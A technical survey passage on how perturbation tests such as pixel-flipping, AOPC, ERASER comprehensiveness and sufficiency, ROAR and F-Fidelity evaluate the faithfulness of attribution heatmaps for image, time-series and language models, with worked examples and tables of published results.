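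Log-probability treats equal ratios alike, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.09 and one from 0.09 to 0.009 both count as 2.3. This suits language models, where the right answer is one of tens of thousands of possible tokens (words or pieces of words) and may start with a small probability. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) tracks the log-probability of the answer. But log-probability has no lower limit. A fall from 0.001 to 0.000001 counts as 6.9, more than the 4.5 for a fall from 0.9 to 0.01, although only the fall from 0.9 would change what a user sees.

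Probability is a reasonable choice for measuring how confident the network remains in its answer. The logit is a reasonable choice for checking a heatmap that divides up a logit. Log-probability helps when the starting probabilities are small. Accuracy measures how many decisions remain correct across a dataset, but is of little use for judging a single heatmap. One forward pass yields both the logit and the probability, so reporting both requires no extra passes. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) sets up insertion and deletion with both.

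### The best and worst attainable scores

Even with the right target score, each combination of network and image allows only a limited range of AOPC values. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show this in *Normalized AOPC* with four tiny models. Each model takes four binary features and outputs 1 when all four are present. The table gives the lowest, highest and average AOPC over all removal orders. Their formula leaves out the zero term for the intact input.

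| Model | Lowest | Highest | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.1·x3 + 0.4·x4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 0.1·x2 + 0.7·x3 + 0.2·x4 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.625 |
| 0.7·(x1 or x2) + 0.3·(x3 or x4) | 0.325 | 0.60 | 0.417 |
| 0.7·(x1 and x2) + 0.3·(x3 and x4) | 0.65 | 0.925 | 0.833 |

A perfect heatmap scores 0.75 on the first model and 0.90 on the second, only because the second model relies mainly on one feature. The worst possible ranking for the "and" model scores better than the best possible ranking for the "or" model, so the last two ranges don't overlap.

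Trained networks differ as much. Edin and colleagues computed the exact limits of AOPC for several text classifiers on 339 short Yelp reviews. The highest attainable AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews. An AOPC of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

### Normalised AOPC

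Their remedy is to rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (score − worst) / (best − worst)

In the four-region example, the worst order, DCBA, has an AOPC of 0.254, and the best, ABCD, has 0.50. BADC scores 0.45, which normalises to (0.45 − 0.254) / (0.50 − 0.254) = 0.80. The arbitrary order CADB scores 0.38, which normalises to 0.51. Halving every score the network returns would not change these normalised values.

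A value of 0.51 is no better than chance here, because the average over all 24 orders is also 0.51. The chance level is not always near one half. For the models in the table above, the average normalised score over all orders is 0.50 on both linear models, 0.33 on the "or" model and 0.67 on the "and" model. Normalising makes the two ends of the scale comparable but not the chance level, so a comparison between models still needs a random baseline for each.

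Finding the limits takes the most computation. The exact version tries every order of removal, and 12 features can be removed in 479 million orders. Storing the network's output for each subset of removed features cuts this to 4,096 forward passes, because the output doesn't depend on the order of removal. But 25 image regions have 33.6 million subsets.

For longer inputs, Edin and colleagues use beam search. The search for the upper limit works like this:

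1. Remove each feature on its own and record the drop.
2. Keep the B partial orders with the largest total drop so far, where B is the beam size.
3. Extend each of them by every feature not yet removed, add the new drop to its total, and again keep the best B.
4. Continue until all features are gone, and take the AOPC of the best order.

A second search that keeps the smallest totals finds the lower limit. Searching takes about B·N² forward passes for N features and a beam of size B. With 100 regions and a beam of 5, that is 50,000 passes, compared with 100 for an ordinary curve. On a graphics processor, a text of 100 features took about a minute with BERT, and one of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. The same limits apply to all heatmap methods tested on the same model and inputs.

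A narrow beam can miss the true limits when features matter only in combination. In the "or" model, no single removal changes the output, so a beam of 1 has to break a tie. If it removes x3 first, it removes x4 next and reports an upper limit of 0.40 instead of 0.60. A perfect heatmap would then get a normalised score of 3.7. To guard against this, Edin and colleagues double the beam size until the limits stop changing. A beam of 5 was enough for most of their datasets, but AG-News, a set of news articles, needed 1,000. They suspect that features matter in combination there, but did not test this.

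Normalised scores can also be unstable when the two limits are very close. If every removal order gives an AOPC between 0.30 and 0.32, a difference of 0.01 becomes half the normalised scale. It is safer to report how wide the ranges are and how many inputs have a very narrow range.

### Which comparisons normalising changes

Edin and colleagues ranked twelve public text classifiers and eight heatmap methods with and without normalising. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical.

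| Dataset | Models, MoRF | Models, LeRF | Methods, MoRF | Methods, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising the scores mostly preserves the ranking of heatmap methods on a given model, but it often changes the ranking of models. The researchers therefore consider it unnecessary for comparing methods on one model, though they note that they tested too few tasks to rule out exceptions.

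They also name eleven published studies that compared models by raw AOPC, including work on training networks to be more interpretable, on self-explaining architectures and on explanations for unfamiliar data. They did not rerun these studies. Only the rankings of their own twelve classifiers were shown to change, so their results don't show which published conclusions would reverse.

Scores still differed widely between models after normalising. On long Yelp reviews, the best method scored 0.75 on a BERT model and 0.44 on a RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suggest that the methods' simplifying assumptions, such as features acting independently, hold less well for the RoBERTa model. Even a normalised score therefore describes how well a method suits a model, and a low score doesn't mean that the model is unfaithful.

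Researchers still compare models without normalising scores. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models and concluded that this often makes LIME and SHAP explanations less faithful. Two of the four researchers had co-written *Normalized AOPC*, but this study averaged raw drops in the model's confidence after removing the top 10% to 50% of tokens. It also found that removing layers changes how confidence relates to accuracy, and when a model is less confident, its confidence has less room to fall. The lower scores could therefore come from worse explanations, a narrower attainable range or both.

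### When the fill looks like one of the classes

Scores can also differ between classes within one model. Suppose a network has learnt to treat a flat signal as class 0, and the experimenter replaces removed values with zero. An input of class 0 then stays in class 0 whichever values are removed, so even a perfect heatmap gets a flat curve, while an input of class 1 moves towards class 0, so its curve falls.

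Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, looked for this effect in time series, where a single time point takes the place of a pixel. They used four public datasets: FordA and FordB (engine noise), Wafer (sensor readings from chip manufacturing) and ElectricDevices (household electricity use). ElectricDevices has seven classes and the others have two. They trained two networks on each dataset, computed heatmaps with five methods for 300 series per class, and replaced 2% of the time points at a time until half had been replaced. Their score is the gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves, averaged over steps.

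To expose differences between classes, they subtract a penalty:

adjusted score = mean score − α · Δ

With two classes, Δ is half the absolute difference between the class means. With more, it is half the average absolute difference over all pairs of classes. They set α to 1, so if two classes contribute equally many series, the adjusted score is the lower of the two class means. For example, class means of 1 and 0 give a mean score of 0.5 and an adjusted score of 0.

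These are the results for occlusion heatmaps with zero as the fill:

| Dataset | ResNet, mean | ResNet, adjusted | InceptionTime, mean | InceptionTime, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| FordB | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| Wafer | 0.138 | 0.013 | 0.278 | 0.016 |
| ElectricDevices | 0.271 | 0.226 | 0.269 | 0.162 |

On FordA with InceptionTime, a mean of 0.205 and an adjusted score of −0.001 imply that one class averaged about 0.41 and the other about zero. The test detected the heatmap's ranking for only one of the two classes. Baer and colleagues point out that ElectricDevices looks better partly because averaging over 21 pairs of classes reduces the effect of any single bad pair.

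The fills with the highest mean scores often had the largest differences between classes. On FordB, none of the fills had much effect on series of class 0. Among constant fills from −2 to 2, 0.5 often gave the best adjusted scores on the two Ford datasets, even though all series had a mean of zero, which made zero the obvious neutral value. Negative fills mostly gave negative adjusted scores.

Baer and colleagues attribute the effect to classes that the networks associate with certain fill values, but they did not test this directly. A simple check is to give the network an input made entirely of the fill and see which class it predicts. They advise reporting results for each class and trying fills that push the prediction towards different classes. Class balance also affects the average score. In Wafer's test set, 89% of the series belong to one class. If the class means were 0.4 and 0,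 the average over this unbalanced test set would be 0.36 or 0.04, depending on which class was more common.

The other possible cause is that the heatmaps really are worse for one class. The same group examined this with artificial data in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025). They hid a pattern, such as a pulse or a sine wave, in 150 time points of noise. The classes differed only in the pattern's height or length. Because they knew where the pattern was, they could also check whether the heatmap marked it.

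In seven of eight datasets, heatmaps located the pattern better in the class where it was taller or longer, so part of the class effect is a real difference between heatmaps. But the perturbation scores were often better for the opposite class and correlated only weakly with the localisation scores. This doesn't prove the perturbation test wrong, because a network can recognise the weaker class by the absence of a strong pattern, and erasing a weak pattern then removes nothing the network relied on. When the patterns differed in length, the researchers also removed 30 points from one class and 60 from the other, which by itself can shift the score.

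### Removing words

Text has no pixels to remove, so in *What is relevant in a text document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017) deleted words by zeroing their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a neural network. They tested LRP and gradient sensitivity on networks that sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They removed up to 50 words from each of 4,963 posts that had at least 100 words, and tracked the networks' accuracy.

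Accuracy can only fall for posts that the network classified correctly and only rise for the others, so they tested the two groups separately. For correctly classified posts, they removed the words that most supported the true topic. For misclassified posts, they removed the words that counted most against the true topic in one test and the words that most supported the wrong answer in another, and accuracy rose in both. LRP produced the largest change in all three tests. Sensitivity scores are never negative, so they largely failed to identify words that counted against a topic.

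A zero vector may be a less unusual input for such a network than a black square is for an image classifier, because these networks already used zero vectors for words missing from the embedding vocabulary. Deleting words creates a new problem, however, because words depend on their neighbours. Networks that processed two or three words at a time lost accuracy faster than one that processed single words, probably because each deletion also obscured the surrounding words.

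Arras and colleagues warned in 2017 that such curves cannot compare different models. Their other classifier was based on word counts, and deleting a word there means something different from zeroing an embedding. To compare models, they used the relevance scores to build a summary of each document and measured how well a separate classifier could recover the topic from that summary. The best network scored 0.808 and the word-count model 0.798. This test measures how informative the highlighted words are about the topic rather than faithfulness.

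DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave the text versions of the test the names that most later work uses. Let m(x) be the predicted class's probability for the full text and r the highest-ranked tokens:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good, as in a MoRF test, but sufficiency should be low because the selected tokens should support the answer nearly as well as the whole text. Edin and colleagues use "sufficiency" for the AOPC under LeRF. The two versions of sufficiency are closely related, as LeRF and insertion are for images, but they average over different steps.

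Texts also differ in length far more than images do. In ERASER's seven datasets, the average length ranges from 16 to 4,761 tokens. DeYoung and colleagues therefore remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. In a text of 16 tokens, 1% and 5% are both less than one token, so what those steps remove depends on rounding. *DocXEval* (2026), which tests models that read documents, likewise removes equal percentages so that every input gets the same number of steps, but neither approach gives every input the same range of possible scores.

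The random baselines in ERASER show how much the scale varies between datasets. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, attention weights got a sufficiency score of 0.122 (lower is better), the same as the random baseline. On e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, LIME got 0.389, which looks much worse but beats the random baseline of 0.487.

Experimenters also remove words in different ways. Some delete the word and close the gap, while others replace it with a mask token, which models such as BERT were trained with. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues used its end-of-text token instead. They suspect that this token disturbs the model when it appears mid-sentence, even if it replaces an unimportant word.

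Deleting words can also leave a fluent text with a different meaning. For example, removing "little" from "very little positive" in a film review leaves "very positive". The score for "negative" may then fall because the new phrase praises the film. Similarly, flipping the blank pixels beside a handwritten 3 draws part of an 8.

### Generated text and the amount of information kept

Decoder-only language models, such as Llama, write one token at a time, each based on everything before it. Free text has no single class whose probability an experimenter could follow. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compare the model's whole probability distribution over the next token before and after the damage. They use the Hellinger distance:

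H(P, Q) = √( ½ · Σ_i (√p_i − √q_i)² )

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For longer answers, they repeat the measurement at every fifth generated token and average the results.

They build on "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) credits to Zhao and Aletras (2023). Instead of removing tokens in order, the soft test zeroes each embedding at random. A token with a relevance of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the sufficiency test and an 80% chance of disappearing in the comprehensiveness test. The scores are relative to D_0, the distance caused by zeroing every token:

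soft sufficiency = max(0, D_0 − D_keep) / D_0

soft comprehensiveness = D_remove / D_0

Both are better when higher, unlike ERASER's sufficiency.

The new problem is that a heatmap with higher values keeps more of the text. On film reviews with Llama, the heatmaps kept between 8 and 80 words on average. Random scores kept the most words and beat six of the seven real methods on soft sufficiency.

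Huang and Chan correct this by raising every relevance value to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π. For example, relevances of 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 average 0.28. To reach a target of 0.425, α must be 0.5, which changes the values to 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The order stays the same, but every method now keeps the same expected share of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

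With this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both main models, Llama and Mistral. The comprehensiveness results are less convincing, because random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on Llama, and the methods' heatmaps generally beat random ones only when π was above 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the tasks need a lot of context or because the methods rank the wrong words highest.

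Huang and Chan's results also show how one dataset whose scores are on a different scale can decide a ranking. Their own heatmap method, Grad-ELLM, has the best average comprehensiveness on Llama across five datasets, 0.919. The methods scored between 1.56 and 2.40 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and between 0.29 and 0.81 on the other four datasets. Values above 1 arise when partial damage shifts the output further than zeroing the whole text does. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average is 0.55, and the method falls from first place to fourth. Huang and Chan also tuned the number of network layers Grad-ELLM combines on these same scores, separately for each dataset and model, but left most of the other methods at their default settings.

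In the soft test, two heatmaps with the same ranking can get different scores, because the relevance values are used as probabilities. This is appropriate if users read the values as degrees of importance, but it makes the results hard to compare with those of ordinary deletion, where only the order counts. Huang and Chan acknowledge that a text with some of its embeddings zeroed is still unlike the text the model was trained on.

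## Whether the drop shows lost evidence or unfamiliar images

The main objection to pixel-flipping is that removing pixels produces images unlike those the network was trained on. The target score may fall for that reason alone, so a steep drop doesn't necessarily mean that the heatmap found what the network used.

How unfamiliar the images are depends on the network's training, as shown by the two ResNet-50s that responded differently to grey patches. Some experimenters fill the removed regions with a neutral colour to limit the problem. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026), for example, uses the training set's median value for each colour channel. A flat, hard-edged patch can still be unfamiliar to the network, even if its colour is common.

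Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) provide direct evidence in *F-Fidelity* that unfamiliarity alone can lower the output. They zeroed random pixels in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. A ResNet's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 56.7% with 5% of the pixels missing, and to 41.8% with 10% missing. A copy of the network that was fine-tuned (trained further) on pictures with random pixels missing stayed at about 73% throughout. The damaged pictures therefore still held enough evidence, and the original network failed because the damage was unfamiliar.

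### When the penalty cancels

When two heatmaps are compared, a penalty for unfamiliarity cancels if it depends only on how much of the image is missing, just as it does in the gap between the MoRF and LeRF curves. Suppose removing pixels in the order given by each heatmap removes evidence worth 0.30 for one and 0.20 for the other. With a penalty of 0.25 for both, the drops are 0.55 and 0.45, so the better heatmap still has the larger drop. But if the penalty is only 0.10 for the better heatmap's pattern of removed pixels and 0.25 for the other's, the drops are 0.40 and 0.45, and the order reverses.

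Even a uniform penalty does harm if it leaves the score no room to fall further. The breast MRI study *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared six heatmap methods with random masking on a three-class transformer, using four kinds of removal. Attention masking excludes the chosen patches from the transformer's computation, much like dropping tokens. The scores are areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

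| Removal | Random order | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

The "black" fill was a value ten standard deviations below the mean, darker than anything in the test scans. If the classifier's output no longer depended on the scan, its average over the three classes would be one third, so black fill could hardly distinguish the methods. The paper draws the same conclusion about all fixed-intensity fills, but its figures clearly support it only for black. The model also classified only 57% of 116 test scans correctly.

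### Scattered pixels and compact blobs

The penalty depends on the pattern, because scattered pixels create more artificial edges than a solid block, which can steepen the curve. The small filters at the start of a convolutional network respond to such edges. With a filter of 3 by 3 pixels, each isolated grey pixel falls inside nine filter positions, so 100 isolated pixels disturb 900 positions. A solid block of 10 by 10 pixels produces only 80 positions that mix grey with original content, all along its border, and 64 positions inside where the filter covers only flat grey.

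*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* reports results that fit this explanation. On ImageNet photographs, masking random pixels at first lowered the score faster than masking the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. Three methods with scattered top pixels (gradient sensitivity, deconvolution and Guided Backprop) always beat three methods, including Grad-CAM, whose top pixels are next to each other. Because the two groups also differ in other ways, the study included an experiment meant to vary the scatter while holding the image content roughly constant.

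Its experiment, reference pixel-flipping, first selects the N pixels that Grad-CAM ranks highest and then masks n of them at random. With N = 12,000 and n = 9,000, for example, the mask lies entirely within Grad-CAM's top 12,000 pixels but leaves 3,000 of them, scattered at random, unmasked. On average, n/N of the masked pixels, here 75%, are also in Grad-CAM's top n. When n equals N, the mask is identical to Grad-CAM's top n. In the study, N ranged from 15,000 to 30,000, out of about 50,000 pixels in an image.

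For every N, this partly random masking lowered the score faster than both Grad-CAM's order and fully random masking, even though Grad-CAM ranked the randomly chosen pixels as less relevant than the top n. The advantage was largest when about half of the N pixels were masked, which is also when the masked pixels are most scattered. If a share p of the area is masked at random, the probability that only one of two neighbouring pixels is masked is 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2.

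The comparison is imperfect because a mask full of holes spreads over a wider area than a solid mask with the same number of pixels, so it may damage the whole dog instead of deleting only its head. The study acknowledges that it could not change the scatter without also changing the area. Grad-CAM's map is also coarse, so it may rank pixels poorly within the top area. Still, the experiment makes it hard to read a steep curve as a measure of relevance alone.

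### Estimating the size of the penalty

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, tried to put an upper limit on the penalty without training anything. They blurred pixels in ImageNet photographs and tracked the accuracy of a ResNet-50. Let F be the area above the accuracy curve under MoRF, and U the same area under LeRF. Each is the sum of an information part and an artefact part:

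F = F_info + F_art

U = U_info + U_art

To isolate the artefacts, they masked each photograph with the heatmap of a different, randomly chosen photograph, shifted by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction. A borrowed mask has the usual texture of that heatmap method but is unrelated to the content of the picture. The information parts should then be about equal under MoRF and LeRF, and they cancel in the difference between the two areas, F_s − U_s:

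F_s − U_s ≈ F_art − U_art

The artefact part of U can't exceed U itself, which gives the limit

F_art ≤ U + (F_s − U_s)

For U, they used the heatmap method with the smallest LeRF area, squared SmoothGrad, which squares the gradients from noisy copies of the image before averaging them. They also counted a negative difference as zero, to be cautious. With up to 40% of the pixels blurred, the results, multiplied by 100, were:

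| Ranking | F | Limit on artefacts | Range left for lost information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 17.3 | 1.0 | 16.3 to 17.3 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 16.8 | 1.0 | 15.8 to 16.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.8 | 1.6 | 13.2 to 14.8 |
| Gradient sensitivity | 12.6 | 1.7 | 10.9 to 12.6 |
| Random | 8.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 to 8.1 |

Only the ranges of the top two methods overlap, so if the limit holds, artefacts can't explain the rest of the ranking. The limit rests on two assumptions. The first is that a borrowed mask does as much damage as the picture's own mask. This may fail because a heatmap often follows the edges in its own picture, and a shifted mask doesn't. The second is that losing information never raises accuracy, which is plausible here because the heatmaps had no negative values and so did not single out counter-evidence. The small limits apply to blur, which disturbs networks less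 than flat fills do.

### Removing and retraining

The best-known response to the objection is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which Hooker and colleagues proposed. It makes damaged images familiar by training new networks on them:

1. Train a network and compute a heatmap for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour.
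3. Train a new network from random starting weights on each modified training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set modified in the same way.

Removing the pixels that a good heatmap ranks highest should remove the evidence from the data, so lower accuracy after retraining is better. Hooker and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, Food101 and Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. They built 540 modified datasets, some of which kept the top pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each to average out chance, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

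They first checked the idea on an artificial problem with 16 features, of which only four carry information about the label:

x = a · z/10 + d · η + ε/10

The label depends on whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of the vector a are nonzero, so only the first four of the 16 features depend on z. The vector d spreads the shared noise η over all 16, and ε is further noise. The experiment used a linear model fitted by least squares and removed features in the worst possible order, uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

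On ImageNet, the networks reached 76.68% accuracy on clean data. When 90% of the pixels were replaced at random, retrained networks still reached 63.53%, while a network without retraining fell to 0.5%. Most of that drop therefore came from the original network's inability to use the remaining pixels. This is strong evidence that unfamiliarity can cause most of the drop in a curve, although replacing 90% of the pixels at scattered positions is a much more severe change than the 15.7% that Samek and colleagues removed in patches.

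The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy with the top 90% of pixels removed. VarGrad is similar to squared SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the noisy gradients.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient sensitivity | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
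| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Gradient sensitivity, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than both random removal and the edge filter. Ordinary SmoothGrad mostly did no better than the single heatmaps it averages. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did far better than all the other methods. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread widely over the image.

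They write that the basic methods did worse than random removal at every level, but in their figures, Guided Backprop did better than random removal on all three datasets, by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points, when only 10% of the pixels were removed.

The poor results also depend on how the experiment sorted the pixels. It ranked pixels in the basic heatmaps by signed value, so those with the strongest negative values ranked last and were not removed. Ranking by squared value instead made all three basic methods slightly better than random.

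The reverse test, in which Hooker and colleagues kept the top pixels and replaced the rest, supports the same conclusion. On Food101, networks reached 83.3% accuracy with only the top 10% of pixels from ordinary SmoothGrad, 83.1% with only the bottom 10%, and about 68% with a random 10%. Both ends of a signed ranking hold pixels with large gradients, which would explain why either end was enough for high accuracy. Mask leakage may also have helped. But the sign alone doesn't explain why squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did well, since squaring a single heatmap helped only slightly.

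### A retrained network is a different network

The usual objection to ROAR is that it tests retrained networks, while a heatmap explains the original one. A retrained network can learn to use evidence that the original ignored. Suppose the original network recognises horses only by a source tag in the corner of the image, and a faithful heatmap marks the tag. A new network trained on images without the tags learns what horses look like and is almost as accurate as the original, so the faithful heatmap gets a bad score. This problem matters most to developers looking for spurious features.

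Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information. They expect redundancy to show up as a sudden fall in accuracy once the last copy of the information is removed, but a late fall doesn't identify which copy the original network used.

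In their artificial problem, the 12 uninformative features contain no information about the label but carry the noise η, and the least-squares model uses them to cancel it. For example, with two features x1 = z + η and x2 = η, the best model computes x1 − x2 = z. Replacing x2 with a constant leaves the noise in the result, so the accuracy of this model falls because it did use x2. The fast fall without retraining was therefore partly a correct finding about the original model. The level curve after retraining shows that a new model can cancel the noise with the remaining features.

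Brocki and Chung (2023) make the same distinction in general terms. ROAR measures how much information is missing when a new network trains, rather than how much of the information used by the original network is missing. They offer this as a hypothesis for why the gradient-based methods did worse than random removal under ROAR but better in their own test.

### Training once on images with missing parts

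Several researchers take a middle course. They train or fine-tune one network on images with random parts missing and use it to test every heatmap method. Because the missing parts don't depend on any heatmap, no method shapes the network that judges it. The approaches differ in which network the heatmap explains:

| Approach | Network the heatmap explains | Network the test uses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixel-flipping | Original | Original |
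| ROAR | Original | New ones for each method and removal level |
| Feature perturbation augmentation | Trained with missing pixels | The same |
| In-domain single deletion score | Fine-tuned with a missing patch | The same |
| F-Fidelity | Original | One fine-tuned copy |

In their 2023 comparison of signed and unsigned heatmaps, Brocki and Chung used feature perturbation augmentation, which trains a model on images with masked pixels. On average, it masks pixels in half of the training batches. For each of these batches, it draws a masking rate, between 0 and 30% for the larger photographs, and zeroes individual pixels at that rate. It also zeroes squares of up to 10 by 10 pixels at a few random places.

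Accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet, from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101 and from 93.0% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10. Training with random erasing, which blanks out rectangles, barely reduced accuracy, but the scores under LeRF still fell at once, as they did on ordinary networks. Training on one kind of damage evidently doesn't prepare a network for another.

The training changed the ranking of heatmap methods a great deal. The table gives the gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves on Food101:

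| Heatmap method | Ordinary network | Trained with masked pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, by value | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| SmoothGrad times input, by value | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Gradient sensitivity | 15.5 | 24.8 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |

The jump from 8.7 to 66.0 has two possible explanations. Brocki and Chung believe that artefacts had hidden the method's quality on the ordinary network. But training with missing pixels may also have changed the network so that its gradients describe it better, in which case the method really was worse on the ordinary network. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because changing the network changed both the heatmaps and the test.

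For the same reason, the approach doesn't help someone who has to check heatmaps for a network already in use. It also prepares the network only for random masking. Masking the pixels a heatmap ranks highest may act more like an adversarial attack, a change chosen to mislead the network. Brocki and Chung suggest adding adversarial training to address this.

### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, delete so little of each image that the deletions exactly match those used in training. They divide each image into 16 patches, delete one patch at a time and record how far the logit falls. They add up the heatmap inside each patch and compute the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 drops. The average over all images is the in-domain single deletion score. It is 1 if the heatmaps order the patches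 perfectly and about 0 if the heatmaps are random.

With P patches and no ties, the rank correlation is

r = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / (P · (P² − 1))

where d is the difference between a patch's two ranks. In the earlier four-region example, deleting A, B, C or D alone lowers the score by 0.40, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02. The heatmap that ranks them ABCD gets r = 1. For BADC, every rank is off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and r = 0.6. The arbitrary order CADB has a sum of 10 and gets exactly 0.

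Before the test, Hesse and colleagues fine-tune the network for 30 epochs (passes through the training set), with one random patch missing from half of the images. Because the patch is chosen at random, its position carries no information about the class. The test compares each intact image with 16 versions that each lack one patch, so intact and damaged images occur in the same proportions as in training.

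Fine-tuning raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images from 76.1% to 76.9%. With the single most damaging patch deleted from each image, it raised accuracy from 41.9% to 54.0%. The fine-tuned network also stayed close to the original. Its probability for the correct class moved by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and a VGG-16.

Hesse and colleagues ran the single deletion test with and without fine-tuning, and also ran ordinary cumulative deletion on the same network architecture. Higher is better in each column, but the cumulative scores are on a different scale:

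| Heatmap method | Cumulative deletion | One patch, original network | One patch, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, random-colour baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Gradient sensitivity | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Gradient times input | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 |

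The last two columns differ only in the fine-tuning, which moved Grad-CAM from first place to second. Over all the methods tested, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, so unfamiliarity changed the order somewhat but did not overturn it. Unfamiliarity can affect the ranking less here than in pixel-flipping, because every heatmap is tested on the same 16 damaged images and so can't gain from the pattern in which its own pixels are removed.

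The ranking was stable across other settings. It had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking under random colours and 0.96 with the ranking under blur, each after fine-tuning with that fill. Five fine-tuning runs from different random seeds gave almost identical results.

A drawback is that with 16 patches, the score doesn't reflect where a heatmap places relevance within a patch. Using 64 patches gives finer detail, but most methods then score between 0 and 0.06, too close together to be useful. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours.

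Deleting only one patch also misses redundant evidence, such as a dog's face and tail when either is enough to identify it, so marking both doesn't improve a heatmap's score. The test suits networks that add up evidence from separate patches. BagNet-33, which was designed to work that way, scored 0.797, far above the best result on the ResNet-50. Its score is high both because the network is easier to explain and because it fits the test's assumptions.

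### Removing only part of the top region

F-Fidelity, the method of Zheng and colleagues, uses the original network's heatmaps but runs the test on a copy fine-tuned with up to 10% of the pixels missing at random. To keep the test images similar to the fine-tuning images, it removes only a random part of the region being tested. If the experimenter tests the top 400 pixels of a 1,000-pixel image, the default is to remove half of them, or 200, but the method removes at most 10% of the image, so it removes 100. The program draws 50 such subsets per image and averages how often the copy stops giving the right answer.

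To check the method, Zheng and colleagues made heatmaps of known relative quality by adding increasing amounts of noise, from none to pure noise. A sound test should rank the cleanest heatmap first. They compared the order under MoRF with the known order for four tests. A correlation of −1 means that the test recovered the known order, and +1 means that it reversed it:

| Heatmaps and dataset | Ordinary deletion | ROAR | Partial removal only | F-Fidelity |
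|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| LayerCAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| Squared SmoothGrad, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
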